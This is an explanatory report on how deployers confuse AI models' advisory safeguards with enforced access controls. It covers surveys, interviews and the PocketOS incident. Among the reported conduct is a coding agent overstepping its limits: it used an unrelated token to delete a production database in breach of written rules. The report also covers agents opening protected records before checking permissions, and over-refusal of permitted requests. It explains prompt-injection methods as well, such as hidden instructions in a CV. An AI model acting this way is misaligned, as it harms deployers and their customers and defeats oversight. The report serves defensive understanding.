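# What deployers get wrong about the safeguards built into AI models, and what follows

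## The difference between a model that refuses and a system that forbids

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models as assistants that answer staff questions and search internal documents. Some assistants are also agents, AI systems that run commands, query databases or send email through software tools. The organisation that puts a model to use is the deployer. Vendors supply the model, the platform it runs on or the product around it, and most of what they sell includes some protection. They train models to decline certain requests, write standing instructions for them and place filters around them.

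A deployer needs to know whether each of these built-in safeguards still holds when the model gets something wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, separates enforced controls from advisory checks on roughly this basis. A payment system that rejects every transfer above a set amount is an enforced control, because it applies the limit whatever the model produces. A second model that reviews transfers and flags doubtful ones is an advisory check, because it works only when its assessments are correct. An instruction to the model is also advisory, because it works only if the model follows it. The industry term "guardrail" obscures this distinction. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, uses it both for filters on a model's text and for permission checks on the tools a model calls.

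Suppose Ines, who works in sales, asks her company's AI assistant what her colleague Marek earns. The assistant runs on a vendor's model and can search the company's documents and personnel database. Company policy lets the payroll manager see Marek's salary but doesn't let anyone in sales see it.

### Safeguards that work on the wording

The first obstacle is a refusal that the vendor trained into the model. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes this training, which shapes what the model tends to produce, from filters outside the model. Whether the model refuses depends on the text it receives. Ines's question names a person and asks about pay, so the assistant will quite likely decline. The payroll manager's identical question looks just as suspicious to the model.

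*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests enterprise agents on tasks set in pairs of simulated companies. The user makes the same request in both companies, but a business record makes it permitted in one and forbidden in the other. A system that judges by the request alone must treat the two alike, so it can be right in at most one. If it instead refuses at random with probability p, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which never exceeds one quarter. Better training on wording cannot raise that limit, because the deciding fact is in the business record. The problem can arise even when the user is honest, since, as Zhao and Lin point out, an honest employee may ask for something that the rules do not allow.

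In practice, models often go by how sensitive the material looks. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar paired test on ten models and examined 500 cases in which a model had failed to carry out a permitted request. In 22% of them, the model refused on grounds such as "this is HR data", without mentioning who had permission. A refusal like this stops the payroll manager as well as Ines, yet the same model may give both of them a table of departmental costs that also lists Marek's pay.

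The deployer or the assistant's vendor can add a rule to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before every question. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications, includes a rule close to the one this company would want, which is to decline whenever a user asks for information about another user. OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. Users can work out most of its rules by watching how the assistant responds, so passwords and access keys do not belong in it. Using it as a security control leaves permission checks to the model. OWASP regards this delegation and the storing of sensitive data in the wrong place as the real faults, and the leaking of the prompt's wording as less important.

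More informative prompts do help. When Siu and colleagues told the models who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do, the share of unauthorised requests that the models did not carry out rose from 40% to 86%. The models still carried out about one unauthorised request in seven.

An input filter scans Ines's question before it reaches the model, and an output filter scans the answer before it reaches her. The platform's vendor usually builds these filters, while the deployer chooses which to switch on and how strict to make them. Unit 42 lists hate speech, violence and attempts to manipulate the model among the things they look for, along with personal identifiers and confidential business data in the case of data-loss-prevention filters. A filter is separate software, so unlike a system prompt, it keeps running when the model has gone wrong. But it too decides based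 on text, and it sometimes blocks what it should allow and allows what it should block. A payment card number has a recognisable format, but Marek's salary is a five-digit number much like the ones in the company's job advertisements. A sentence containing his salary is a leak if Ines reads it but ordinary work if the payroll manager does. To tell these cases apart, a filter would need the reader's identity and the company's access rules, and it would then be acting as an access control.

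### One stream of text

Nobody has tried to mislead the assistant so far. Deliberate manipulation weakens the advisory safeguards further, because the software around the model joins the system prompt, Ines's question, and any retrieved documents and tool results into one sequence, with labels marking each part's source. The model predicts its next words from the whole sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the labels do not reliably determine whose text the model obeys.

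Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in the input that makes the model follow the instructions of someone who has no right to give them. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the injection indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page, email or tool result. The person using the assistant may then be innocent. For example, an applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to recommend an interview, and the recruiter who asks for a summary never sees it.

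Engineers have fixed comparable faults in older technologies. Telephone networks once carried switching commands on the same line as voices, which let callers who could whistle the right tones control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. Database programmers faced a similar problem when text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. They fixed it with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text cannot run as a command.

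In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent of the protection databases have against SQL injection. A model doesn't separate instructions from other text; it only predicts the next piece of text. Training it to give some text priority, or marking other text as data, makes a successful injection less likely but still possible. David C therefore advises designers to assume that the model can be confused, and to rely more on safeguards outside it that limit what the system can do.

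A permission check in a database is such a safeguard. It compares the account and the requested row with a table of rights, and the contents of the prompt don't affect the comparison. The database will deny a manipulated model's request for Marek's row no matter how often or in what form the model sends it.

### Why permissions must come before retrieval

Most company assistants answer from documents that were not in their training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document collection and copies the best matches into the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The search ranks documents by relevance, and the salary spreadsheet is the most relevant document in the company for Ines's question.

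Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write down the condition that ordinary search leaves out. For a user u, a query q and a collection D, a secure search returns only

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where θ is the relevance threshold and P is the access policy. Ordinary search applies the first half alone. When Arceo and Narsing let several organisations share one document store on those terms, between 98% and 100% of their test queries brought back another organisation's data.

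An output filter checks the model's answer, after the spreadsheet has entered the prompt. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything it receives. A leak need not contain the figure itself, so "Marek earns rather more than you do" would pass a filter that looks for salaries. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested an output filter that stopped one model from copying any long passage from its sources. A questioner who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts. The spreadsheet can also stay in the conversation and shape answers several turns later.

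Agents that look up records themselves often open a protected record before checking whether the user has a right to it. This accounted for 78% of the violations that Zhao and Lin recorded in forbidden cases. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did it in about a third of the forbidden cases and then refused the forbidden action every time, so a reviewer who checked only its final answers would have missed these violations.

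The check can also run between the search and the prompt. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of assistants that store information for later use, found that searching without checking permissions put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts. Checking permissions before ranking the results reduced that to none, with no loss of permitted material. Removing forbidden results after the search had the same effect, because the check still came before the prompt.

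There are still good reasons to put the permission filter inside the search. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) warns against filtering afterwards because the data has by then leaked into the application. Arceo and Narsing add that a search returns a fixed number of matches, so forbidden documents can take the places of permitted ones. Liu and colleagues, who reviewed 118 studies of protection in such systems, cite one in which fetching first and checking later exposed unauthorised material in 86% of queries, and another in which rules inside the database cut leakage between customers to zero over 1,000 queries.

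Vendors sell search products that can apply the check, including one that Microsoft documents, which limits results according to the user's identity, groups and roles. But the deployer has to supply correct permissions and keep them current. In the design that Microsoft describes for SharePoint, its document-storage product, the search index holds a copy of each document's permissions, so a person who loses access may still find the document until that copy is updated. And if someone has shared the salary spreadsheet with the whole company, the search will give it to Ines because the permissions allow her to see it.

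### The tool call and the database

When the assistant consults the personnel database, the model only writes a request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request. The deployer decides which tools the harness offers, and the harness won't run any others, whatever the model writes. But this limit is coarse, because permission to look up employee records covers Marek's record as well as Ines's own.

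The outcome then depends on whose account the tool uses. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents call tools with their own credentials, not the user's. If the assistant's account can read every salary, the request passes the database's permission check and the database returns the figure. Only the advisory safeguards can then keep it from Ines. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds authority on behalf of many people uses it for someone who lacks it. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source harnesses and found no check in any of them that compared a tool call with the user's permissions.

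It is better to pass Ines's identity through to the database. The deployer's administrator writes a rule that sales staff may read only their own rows, and the database applies it to every query, so a query made for Ines does not return Marek's row. Her identity has to come from her login, because if the model fills in the user's name in the tool call, the check depends on the model again.

This is an example of least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the access needed for a task. OWASP extends the principle to whole agents. When tasks need different levels of access, it recommends using separate agents, each with the minimum access for its task.

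Permission checks establish whether an account may do something, not whether its owner wanted it done. If the payroll manager's assistant reads a document with a hidden instruction to send out the salary list, the database will release the list because the account is authorised. Siu and colleagues note that no access list can catch this case, because the check would have to trace which text prompted the call. Least privilege limits the damage, as does requiring a person to approve anything leaving the company. David C relays a stricter suggestion, that a model handling someone's text should drop to that person's level of access while it does so. Enforcement does not make an assistant useful, either. With every unauthorised call blocked, the models in SudoBench still completed only 63% of the requests they should have carried out.

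### Four mistaken beliefs

Deployers who mistake an advisory safeguard for an enforced boundary can make several errors. The most obvious is believing that a written rule prevents an action. A rule in a system prompt makes the action less likely, but the action remains possible as long as the account the tool runs under has the necessary rights.

A vendor's filter inspects text on its way in or out, so it is also a mistake to believe that it protects data. Permissions on the search and the database determine who can reach the data, and switching on a filter doesn't change them.

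A third mistake is to assume that default settings are safe. A vendor chooses defaults without knowing who works for the deployer or what each person is allowed to see. OpenClaw, one of the harnesses that Siu and colleagues examined, assumes "one trusted operator", according to its security policy. Although that assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, it is a poor one for a tool that a whole sales department shares.

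The last mistaken belief is that safeguards come with the model. Only the trained refusals are part of the model. The platform provides the filters and the harness limits the tools, so a deployer who gets the same model by another route may have neither. The deployer, not the vendor, is responsible for the permissions that keep Ines from seeing Marek's salary.

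## What surveys and interviews show about deployers' beliefs

It is harder to say how many deployers hold these beliefs. Security companies paid for most of the surveys on AI agents, and their questions cover confidence, permissions and incidents. Two academic studies interviewed people who build AI products, and one security company examined the settings in its customers' cloud accounts. None of the researchers asked directly whether people rely on a model's refusals to keep others from accessing data, so any conclusion about that belief is an inference.

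### Confidence in permissions

The sharpest contrast between confidence and practice comes from an August 2026 survey that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. It covered 202 IT and security leaders, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access and only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act.

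With 94% confident and 67% not applying least privilege, at least 61% of respondents must have been in both groups, although the 94% includes people who were only somewhat confident. The news site TechInformed reports that the least-privilege question was about new agents, and that 38% of respondents gave these broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Some of them may have believed that the reviews had since removed any excess access. But periodic review is a weak basis for confidence when 47% of respondents had no automated, central inventory of their agents.

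The share of organisations with some enforced boundary may be well above 34%. Another 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions, which Cequence Security describes in its release as checking at the wrong time or not at all. But a narrow standing permission is still an enforced boundary if a database applies it to every query, even though it does not depend on who is asking.

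EMA's respondents expressed confidence in permissions. If they were wrong, they had chosen the right kind of safeguard but misjudged how well they had set it up, which is a different mistake from relying on a refusal. The result can be the same, because an agent with too much access has only advisory safeguards between it and the data. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, describes a gap between written and enforced policy in his comments to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026).

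The 65% in that headline is the sum of two answers. Of the 202 respondents, 29% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope with measurable impact, and 36% said they had caught such an action before it did material harm. Mascellino gives the 65% and then adds that 35.6% had a near miss "alongside those incidents", so a reader could count the near misses twice and conclude that every organisation was affected. But just over a third of respondents knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

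Respondents to another survey were much less sure of their agents. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, 53% said that agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said that this never happened. These figures come from an announcement by the Alliance, a non-profit industry body. An agent normally can't exceed a permission that a database enforces, so the most likely explanation is that people intended narrow limits but granted wider ones.

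How confident deployers sound depends a good deal on the question, and in two surveys many expressed doubts about their organisation's controls. ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts* reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which 43% said their organisation lacked proper controls for managing agents. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes a Rubrik Zero Labs survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, 86% of whom expected agents to outpace their organisation's security guardrails within a year.

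Survey summaries can also misstate how confident respondents are. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security and IT professionals supported by the security company Netskope, says that "confidence is down". But its chart shows that 29% of respondents felt less confident than a year earlier, while 31% felt somewhat more confident and a further group felt significantly more confident.

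### Which safeguards deployers rely on

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports more direct evidence of what deployers believe, from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Respondents named their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last. Guardrails, defined as instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top. Yet most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

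Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that companies put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to say in advance what it should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has proved useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he says, but rarely do. If Nandakumara is right, many deployers know that permissions are a stronger safeguard than those built into the model, but use the built-in ones because they are already there.

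The survey measured which controls people consider important, not whether they expect a guardrail to serve as a permission check. Containment from outside the AI also ranked near the top, so some respondents may have had an enforced boundary as well as guardrails. Others may have chosen guardrails because offensive output worried them more than access to data.

In its July 2026 survey, the technology publication VentureBeat asked enterprises where their agent security comes from. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* describes this security as "overwhelmingly borrowed" from model providers and the largest cloud companies. In August, 92% of enterprises defaulted to these suppliers for security, according to VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain...*.

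That figure is high, but besides refusals and filters, suppliers such as cloud companies also provide the account systems and permission checks that enforce access. In the August survey, 65% of enterprises enforced agents' permissions, so if both figures describe the same enterprises, at least 57% both relied on suppliers and enforced permissions. Relying on suppliers' defences also doesn't imply much confidence in them, since VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that this confidence had fallen.

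In August, only 18% of the enterprises surveyed isolated their highest-risk agents by running them where a failure could not easily spread to other systems, down from three in ten in July. The July survey covered 107 enterprises, and the AI news site AInauten, in *Studie zeigt Sicherheitslücke bei AI-Agenten*, warns against treating its results as a general rule for the market. With samples this small, the drop may be due more to who answered than to any change in practice. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to protection. Enterprises that had suffered an incident rated their security tools higher than those that had not, while those that isolated their riskiest agents were less satisfied.

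Cybersecurity Insiders asked how organisations mainly enforce their AI security policies. The most common answer, at 31%, was written rules that rely on users to comply. Another 23% blocked violations in real time, 20% looked for them afterwards, 15% used controls on the device, and 11% had no policy or did not enforce one. The written rules are for employees, so the survey is not direct evidence about system prompts. But a company that thinks a written rule is enough to control its staff could easily make the same mistake about its model.

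A less prominent but more relevant result from the same survey concerns AI traffic between machines, with no person involved. For this traffic, 28% of respondents relied entirely on the vendor platform's security without verifying it independently, 36% couldn't see the traffic at all, and 14% inspected it as rigorously as traffic from users. The 28% figure measures unchecked trust in vendors, though respondents may have been thinking of encryption or login systems rather than anything the model does.

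The words "policy" and "guardrail" are similarly ambiguous elsewhere. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by the software company Gravitee, in which 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions. But "policy" can mean either a document or a rule that software applies.

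In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses to a survey for Token Security, and 66% reported having clear guardrails that define agents' boundaries. When an agent went beyond its scope, 11% blocked the action automatically, 38% required a person's approval, and 24% required a log entry, which does not stop the action. An approval step also enforces a boundary if the system waits for the person, so up to 49% may have enforced one, although cybersecurity marketing tends to stress the 11%.

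To measure the belief itself, a researcher could describe Ines's request for Marek's salary and ask respondents what would stop the assistant from answering. They would choose among the model's refusal, the system prompt, a filter, and permissions on the search and the database. The researcher could then compare their answers with how their companies had set up the assistant.

### Missing guardrails in cloud accounts

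Data on how companies configure their systems avoid some of the problems of asking people. Orca Security's *State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data that the company's software collected from the production cloud accounts of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of that year. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, offers optional protections called Guardrails, which include content filters, policy controls and checks on whether an answer has support in its source material. Of the organisations using Bedrock, 57.1% had not configured any Guardrails.

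Orca Security overstates this result in its summaries. In one, it says that 57% of Bedrock organisations "run agents without guardrails", and in the foreword it extends the claim to more than half of all organisations building with AI. But it found Bedrock agents in only 8% of organisations. A company that uses Bedrock just to summarise text would count towards the 57% without running an agent.

Companies may leave Guardrails off because they trust the model's trained refusals, but they may also have forgotten, judged their use harmless, or put another supplier's filter in front of the model. The settings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but other findings in the report suggest widespread neglect. Of 104,390 alerts about known vulnerabilities in AI software packages for which a fix existed, 104,284 were still open. Among deployments of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's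 Azure cloud, 94% still relied on access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them, instead of identities that the cloud platform manages. Nobody could expect a model's good behaviour to fix either problem, so general neglect explains the missing Guardrails at least as well as misplaced trust does.

Nor does the 57% show how many organisations lacked access control, since Guardrails mostly judge content and companies set database permissions separately.

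### Different incidents and interested sponsors

Survey reports often present a high rate of incidents as proof that deployers' confidence is misplaced. These rates vary greatly. The highest comes from a Rubrik-supported survey of more than 800 business decision-makers by Economist Enterprise. According to an announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident related to agents.

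| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence Security, in TechInformed | An agent acting out of scope with measurable impact | 29% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, with Netskope | An operational issue caused by an AI tool in the past year | 37% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| VentureBeat, August | An agent security incident or near miss | 53% |
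| EMA for Cequence Security, in TechInformed | An agent acting out of scope, near misses included | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Survey of 1,100 decision-makers, in Zorz | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| Gravitee, in OODA Loop | Agent security incidents in the past year | 88% |
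| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik, in AAP | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Even the two figures of 65% measure different things. In the Token Security survey, no respondent said there had been no material business impact. In EMA's, more than half of the 65% had caught the problem before it caused material harm. The samples differ too. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise survey already had agents in live use, whereas EMA included organisations still evaluating them.

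Most sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes. Token Security, for example, sells software that enforces least privilege for agents, and it paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire. Netskope sells real-time controls, and the report it supported recommends real-time enforcement. Sponsors benefit when a survey finds that customers are confident, exposed and already suffering incidents. That is a reason to rely on the exact question and the full set of answers rather than the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

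Several summaries also use the wrong denominator. Cequence Security writes that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned". EMA asked respondents what happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, and 31% gave one of those answers, so the figure is a share of respondents, not pilots. Cybersecurity Insiders reports that 39% of organisations had a near miss involving exposed data and that 17% "of those" changed nothing afterwards. In its chart, the 17% is a share of everyone surveyed, or about 44% of those with a near miss.

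The same report concludes that fewer than one in ten organisations running agents can stop a harmful action before it happens. It bases this on the 9% of respondents who could reliably do so. Another 24% could stop some actions. But only 33% of respondents had agents in approved production use. Many of the others had banned agents or confined them to experiments, so they may never have needed such a control.

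In EMA's sample, 91% of respondents worked in technology functions and 71% belonged to organisations headquartered in North America. Security staff are most likely to know that a refusal isn't a permission check. A sales director who buys an assistant for the department may think it is one, and surveys of this kind seldom include such people.

### How developers explain their choices

Unlike survey percentages, interviews can show why someone left a control out. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China who build AI agents independently, alone or in small teams. They recruited most participants through the social platforms Rednote and WeChat. Eighty people answered a screening questionnaire, and all 28 who qualified took part. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average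 and covered agents the participants had built.

Six participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had not added server-side protective controls because they assumed reputable services were secure by default. This is the most direct link in these studies between trust in a vendor and a missing control. The assumption was about the service as a whole, including how it sends and stores data. The study does not report that anyone skipped a permission check because they expected the model to refuse.

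Ten participants shifted responsibility for risks to platforms, other suppliers or users. One of them, P11, argued that anything that went wrong on a provider's platform or cloud service was the provider's problem. P11 also complained that platforms make developers sign an agreement at registration that the platform is not responsible. P11 evidently knew that the provider had disclaimed responsibility but still held it responsible.

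Few participants had looked closely at what their suppliers promised. Twenty-one rarely read formal documents such as privacy policies before adding another company's service to their product, and one explained that they needed the service whatever the document contained. Thirteen described the platforms' operations as opaque.

Participants worried most about harmful content and false answers. Refusals and content filters address these problems, and a developer who thinks of security in those terms might well regard a model that refuses reliably as secure. Zhang and colleagues did not test that connection, but they found large gaps in what participants knew about attacks. Only one brought up prompt injection unprompted. Eleven did not know of risks such as model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to defeat a model's checks, even after the interviewer named them. Another participant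 had seen a viewer's comment make an AI presenter drop its role and start meowing, a successful injection that caused no serious harm.

Some of the same developers had nevertheless set limits that did not depend on trust. Ten confined their agents to fixed workflows, which left the model less freedom to choose its own steps. Another participant, P18, had learned from experience to apply the principle of least privilege, though without using the term. P18 kept certain kinds of data entirely out of the AI's reach and warned that an agent that could not finish its task might look for database credentials.

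These interview counts don't measure how common a belief is. Six people mentioned the assumption about reputable services unprompted, and others may have shared it without saying so. Zhang and colleagues also note that volunteers may be more engaged than most independent developers, and that developers under other legal systems may behave differently. Large companies usually have security staff to question an assumption that a lone developer can act on unchallenged.

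*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who build software on models trained by others. Their products ranged from chatbots to speech recognition, and some of them worked with legal or compliance teams. The researchers interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 practitioners. They then sorted all 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, by the concerns raised in the interviews.

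Eight of the 16 interviewees relied on the companies behind the models to follow good safety practice, often because of the company's reputation. This resembles the third and fourth mistaken beliefs, that default settings are safe and that safeguards come with the model. But 14 of the 16 tested the model's safety themselves, including at least six of those eight. Seven filtered the model's inputs or outputs. Trust in the supplier had not generally replaced interviewees' own checks, although only five had studied information about a model, such as research papers or benchmark results, while preparing to use it. The survey gives no score for reliance on suppliers, so the interviews are the only measure of it.

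The checks mostly concerned the model's behaviour. None of the 15 practices that Gao and colleagues list is specifically a check on what each user may see. The nearest is following security practices, for which interviewees mentioned encryption, backups and storing data on their own premises. This may be partly because the study was about failures of the AI component, so a developer might not think to mention database permissions. The omission fits the idea that developers look for safety in the model, but doesn't establish it.

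In the survey, 87% of developers rated leaks and privacy breaches from the model as very or extremely important. Only 18 of the 874 incidents (2%) involved such a leak or breach, while 440 involved an unreliable model. Gao and colleagues note that the database mainly records failures that users encounter. If an assistant showed Ines her colleague's salary, the company would probably deal with it privately, so the low count is poor evidence that such leaks are rare.

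Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes over-reliance on a system's output, received the lowest average importance score of any concern but appeared in 270 incidents (31%). In a typical case, a company automated layoffs without human oversight. Relying too much on a system's output is different from relying too much on its safeguards, so the figure should not count as evidence that deployers mistake refusals for access control.

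Asked about obstacles, survey respondents agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of staff made their work harder. Vendors could help these developers by explaining more clearly what their models do and do not protect. But most of the independent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed would probably not have read the explanation.

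## Written rules that did not stop coding agents: PocketOS, Replit and Amazon

Some deployers take the precaution of giving their agents written rules. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had told his coding agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using, along with every recent backup Crane could find.

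The relevant safeguards at PocketOS were the written rules, the approval settings in the coding product and the permissions on the company's hosting account. Prompt injection played no part, because nobody had attacked the company or hidden instructions in its files. Trained refusals also mattered little, because programmers routinely ask for storage to be deleted. Agents had already caused similar damage at Replit in July 2025 and, according to the Financial Times, at Amazon that December.

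### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It used a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it stored its data on Railway, a cloud platform. The fullest account of the incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X the next day.

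The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login did not match what the system expected. To clear the problem, it set about deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage in which Railway keeps a database, although nobody had told it to delete anything. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs and gives whoever presents it the permissions attached to it. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

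PocketOS had created the token to add and remove the web addresses of its services. Crane writes that he had no idea it could do anything else. The token carried authority over the whole account, including the power to delete production storage. The agent used it to send Railway one command naming the volume to delete. Railway's software checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, all within nine seconds. The access control worked correctly, but the token's permissions were far wider than the job needed.

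The volume held production data, and its backups were lost with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's payment system continued to bill some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

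Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. A Railway spokeswoman blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the request (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovery took 30 minutes, as both men confirmed to ABC News or on X (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

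Railway had kept separate copies of the data elsewhere, and PocketOS got its data back. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed it on Monday. Chandler, writing a week later, still says PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup, although the same article quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, and the work of repairing their records.

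### The rules the agent cited

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent's reply, which made the post famous, listed the rules it had broken. Some came from the system prompt that Cursor, the product's vendor, writes for the agent. Others came from PocketOS's project rules, a file of standing instructions that Cursor adds to the model's input with each request.

The reply quoted an order from the project rules, in capitals and with an expletive, never to guess. It also quoted Cursor's system prompt, which said "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that keeps successive versions of code, and some of its commands can overwrite a team's work. Deleting a volume at a hosting company does not involve git, so Cursor's rule, read literally, did not forbid what the agent did. The reply connected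 the rule to the deletion by calling the deletion far worse than one of the git commands named in the rule. Chandler's summary of the instructions the agent ignored leaves out the word "git", which makes Cursor's rule sound broader than it was.

PocketOS's own rule was broader. Crane later showed his files on camera to an interviewer from ServiceNow, a software company that sells controls for AI agents. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, the project rules directly prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. That includes deleting a volume. Crane writes that both safeguards failed at once, but only his own rule clearly applied, because Cursor's did not cover storage.

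A general rule avoids such gaps but relies on the model to recognise when it applies. According to the agent's reply, it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A model that assumes this could read the rule against destroying production data and still send the command. A permission check does not depend on what the model assumes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the same confusion in July 2026, when a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production system for a test one and wiped its database, which backups only partly restored.

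However, the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. When asked to explain itself, a language model produces a plausible answer from the text in its context, which here included the rules and an accusing question. ServiceNow warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, yet in the same article it uses the reply to argue that the model understood the rules and did not fail. If the warning is right, the reply cannot establish either claim. The session log is better evidence because it records what the agent did.

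One deletion doesn't show how often written rules work. PocketOS's rules may have prevented dozens of smaller mistakes that nobody noticed. Siu and colleagues found that fuller prompts greatly reduced unauthorised actions but didn't eliminate them. A company that runs an agent all day will eventually see one. Crane reached the same conclusion, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement has to be built into the token system and the code that handles deletions.

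### Railway's account

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands, had always carried out commands that came with a valid token. Automated deployment scripts relied on this, and the API treated the agent as it would have treated a script.

When someone deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it, and the customer could undo the deletion in the meantime. The API command skipped the wait. Abdelwahab calls the address that received it a "legacy endpoint", though it was still accepting commands in April 2026. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well. A Railway customer, sungkhum, asked about the change in a thread on the company's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and the reply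 confirms that the website had long had a grace period and the API command had not.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively unrestricted. Abdelwahab answers that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or even one environment, such as staging, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. But he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. In The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, an outside programmer who tried the process saw no warning and no option to limit the token.

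Crane is wrong that Railway offered no limits at all, but his more important complaint is correct, because none of the token types that Abdelwahab lists restricts what the holder may do. If PocketOS had needed to manage the web addresses of its production services, it would have needed a token with access to production, and that token could also have deleted the volume. Railway does offer finer permissions through a separate login system, but it designed that system for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

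Crane and Abdelwahab also differ over the backups. Crane understood from Railway's documentation that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the API command also deleted the backups' entries, which made them look unavailable, but that Railway's offsite disaster copies survived. A customer still can't plan around a backup that only the vendor can find. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

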